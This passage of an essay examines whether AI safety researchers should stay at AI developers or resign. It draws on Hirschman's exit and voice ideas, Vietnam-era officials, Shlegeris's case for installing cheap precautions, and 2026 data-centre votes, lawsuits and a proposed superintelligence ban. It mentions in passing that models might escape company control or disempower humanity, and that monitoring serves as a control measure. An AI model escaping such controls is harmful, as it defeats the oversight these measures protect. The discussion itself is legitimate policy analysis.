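This result depends on q − p, and no researcher can measure a difference as small as one in 2,500. If the developer would replace her with someone equally careful, the difference is zero and leaving is worth 0.3 again. If her resignation would alarm a regulator into acting, q might be 1.96 per cent, and leaving would be worth 0.7. Her threat would then be credible, even though she feared the catastrophe as much as before.

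### Officials who did not resign over Vietnam

Hirschman wondered why hardly any senior American officials resigned in protest over the Vietnam War. Each doubter could tell himself that if he left, people who wanted more bombing would make the decisions. When all the doubters reason like this, none resigns, and the president learns that he can overrule them without consequence.

Hirschman did not entirely dismiss officials' excuse for staying. When governments can do enormous harm, he thought, the world may need some enlightened officials who will put up with a great deal so that they are still in government when a disastrous crisis comes. But their patience is useful only if they speak out at the decisive moment, and he suspected that officials in Washington were too patient.

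Thomson (1968) was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he described how officials who supported the war made doubters feel at home, a process he called the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts, they encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They occasionally asked him to argue against escalation but kept escalating. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given his view a full hearing. Thomson admitted that he too had enjoyed it when his White House employer called him his "favorite dove".

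Hirschman, who knew Thomson's article, added that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so his colleagues can discount his objections before he makes them. By agreeing to be one of the team, he also gives up his best weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials gave way on one issue to save their influence for a later one, then did the same when the later one came. Some officials who doubted the war spent their time defending it, because their superiors thought they would be good at calming its critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to its title.

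Thomson was guessing at his colleagues' motives, and he conceded that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Argument from inside did eventually have some effect in March 1968, when Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, helped persuade President Johnson to stop bombing most of North Vietnam. But by then the Tet offensive had shaken public support for the war, so Clifford did not have to rely on argument alone.

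### Staying to install cheap precautions

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a practical case for staying in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a rushed developer that pays lip service to the danger of AI systems with aims of their own. Only ten employees take the danger seriously, and they have so little influence that they can introduce a precaution only if the company would find it easier to tolerate than to fire them. The precautions have to be cheap and must not complicate anyone else's work, or colleagues will remove them.

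Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially. They could collect evidence of danger, use safety research that people elsewhere had done for them, and make it harder for a model to escape the company's control. He usually advises researchers not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to install reasonable safeguards, so one more person would make less difference. In terms of the game, he thinks q − p is largest at the companies that care least about safety.

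Several readers thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost no useful precaution leaves other people's work undisturbed, though checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact might come close. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten getting 3 per cent of the company's computing power, but the same reader guessed 0.3 per cent. At a developer that spent $10 billion a year on computing, those shares would be worth $300 million and $30 million. Others feared that the company would keep the ten from learning what other teams were doing, or stop hiring people who worried about such things. These doubts are reasonable, since OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

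Even so, the ten employees Shlegeris describes have a better reason to stay than Ball had. Ball could only argue, and his colleagues could listen politely and carry on. The ten can build a monitoring system that works whether or not managers agree with them, and they can check that it is running. But if they are limited to precautions that disturb nobody, they cannot stop a release, and the company can cite those precautions as proof that it is careful.

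### What resigning can add

Hirschman thought that when a public evil is at stake, the real choice is often between voice from inside and voice from outside, because someone who resigns in protest can keep fighting the organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo did this after he left OpenAI. A researcher who leaves also stops the company from using her presence as evidence that it listens.

Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning and still leads alignment science at Anthropic. There is no evidence that Anthropic has domesticated him. But if he repeated the warning every year while the company carried on as before, his colleagues might come to regard it much as Johnson's advisers regarded Ball's warnings.

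Researchers who each decide separately whether to resign may also get the wrong answer. Suppose a developer can manage without any one of its ten safety researchers, but cannot test a model for release if all ten go. Each researcher correctly concludes that resigning alone would only raise the risk, so all ten stay and the release goes ahead. If they resigned together, the developer would have to delay the release. OpenAI's staff jointly threatened to resign in November 2023 to bring back their chief executive. Such a threat would fail at the company Shlegeris imagines, which would willingly release the model without the tests.

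### Tests to set in advance

An employee who has spent years explaining why she stays is a poor judge of whether she should. To guard against this, she can write down before the next dispute what would show that she has influence and what would make her leave. She could give a copy to a friend outside the company, leaving out anything confidential.

For example, a researcher might write in January that she expects the company to monitor all internal use of its models by the end of June, and to postpone any release whose safety tests are unfinished. She also writes that she will resign if the board drops its promise to test. In June, the monitoring is running, but the company has released a model with half the tests undone. She has evidently influenced an easy precaution but not a release. She may stay for the sake of the monitoring, but she can no longer justify staying on the grounds that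 she is holding back releases.

The date matters because people easily renew a hope. Thomson recalled that after the air strikes on North Vietnam began, he and others kept going through 1965 and 1966 because they believed peace talks were no more than six months away.

She can also check her diary. If she spends most of her week explaining the company's decisions to outsiders and very little of it changing them, she has the same job as Thomson's colleague. She should ask, too, whether she would stay if her shares were worth nothing, and whether her likely replacement would do the work any worse.

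Such tests can miss real influence. Managers may decide not to propose a reckless release because they know she would object, and no list of predictions would record that. But she could say "it would have been worse without me" whatever the company did. If that is the only evidence she can offer her friend after a year, she should probably leave.

### People with nothing to withdraw

Most people cannot leave an AI developer, because they have no job, shares or subscription to give up. Emigrating would not protect them from a danger that crosses borders. Apart from the conscience of people inside the companies, their protection depends on voice, and only a state can turn their voice into a rule that a developer must obey.

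If Schoppa is right in *Taking Voice Seriously*, people who cannot leave should find it easier to protest. But the dictator in his example hurt everybody at once by raising the price of water. A catastrophe caused by AI is uncertain and has not happened, so people have less reason to organise against it than against a noisy building nearby.

American voters organised against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, ten states held 41 local votes on data centres, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them outright. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 measures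 limiting data centres in the year to 13 November and one favouring them. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on whether the city could issue up to $50 billion of bonds for a single project.

Some of the measures were only advisory, but the binding ones are a strong form of constitutional voice. They were aimed at voters' worries about water, electricity, land and noise, not at catastrophe. Voters therefore had their strongest say over harms they could also have escaped by moving away.

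A company that one town turns away can also build in another. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one exception in November, voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. The mayor objected to reading the result as a simple referendum on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). If whole states refused to host data centres, computing power would become scarcer and developers might train models more slowly, but nobody would have to test a model before releasing it.

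### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from company leaders such as Amodei and Elon Musk. Outsiders can therefore use insiders' public statements as evidence, even if those statements change nothing at the company.

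The nonprofits also say that the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work. They need a claim like this because California lets private parties sue under that law only if they have themselves lost money or property, which a resident who is merely in danger has not. The judge may also hesitate to halt five companies' work largely because of a harm that has not yet occurred.

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, among other things. In September he asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. He believes OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). In October eight more states sued the company, asking a court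 to forbid it to develop self-improving AI unless it can ensure that such models are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The request may have added pressure, but the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a good reason to pause.

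### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set the limit. Their bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy two kinds of system:

- AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so;
- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

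Developers would have to pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

No company's board could revise such a law. But the wording about human abilities could be read to cover models already on sale, so opponents can easily argue against the law, and courts would find it difficult to interpret.

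Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Supporting a law lets them use their voice without resigning or relying on their managers to listen. Thomson's colleagues, by contrast, seldom took their objections outside the government while they served in it.

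In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass. Democrats won control in the November elections, and many of them want to regulate AI. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override a veto.

### Slow governments with interests of their own

One drawback of relying on states is that they act slowly. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, and a new federal agency could need years to hire staff and write rules, while developers release new models every few months. Sanders and Casar partly address this by putting the pause before the rules. Slow procedure also has a benefit, because it delays a law's repeal as well as its passage. Anthropic's promise to pause, by contrast, ended the day a new policy took effect.

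Governments may also want weaker limits than developers do, as the Pentagon did when it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use. According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of falling behind China. Developers make the same argument about their competitors, so moving the decision from a board to a government does not remove the collective action problem.

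But the many bodies that make up a government often disagree. A federal court overturned most of the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic, and state attorneys general are suing OpenAI while the White House encourages developers to police themselves. People who cannot leave are safer when they can turn to several authorities. They would lose some of that protection if Congress overrode state AI laws and put little in their place.

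The objection that states represent only their own citizens is harder to answer. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. The rest have no vote for the Congress that would decide on the ban, although a global catastrophe would affect them too. The bill could protect them by committing the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, backed by export controls, but it would not give them a say in the decision.

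*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the heads of AI companies were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar presented the bill. The UN cannot make a developer obey unless the country where the developer works cooperates. Protection for someone in Nairobi therefore depends on what Kenya's government can persuade the American and Chinese governments to accept, though neither relies much on Kenya.
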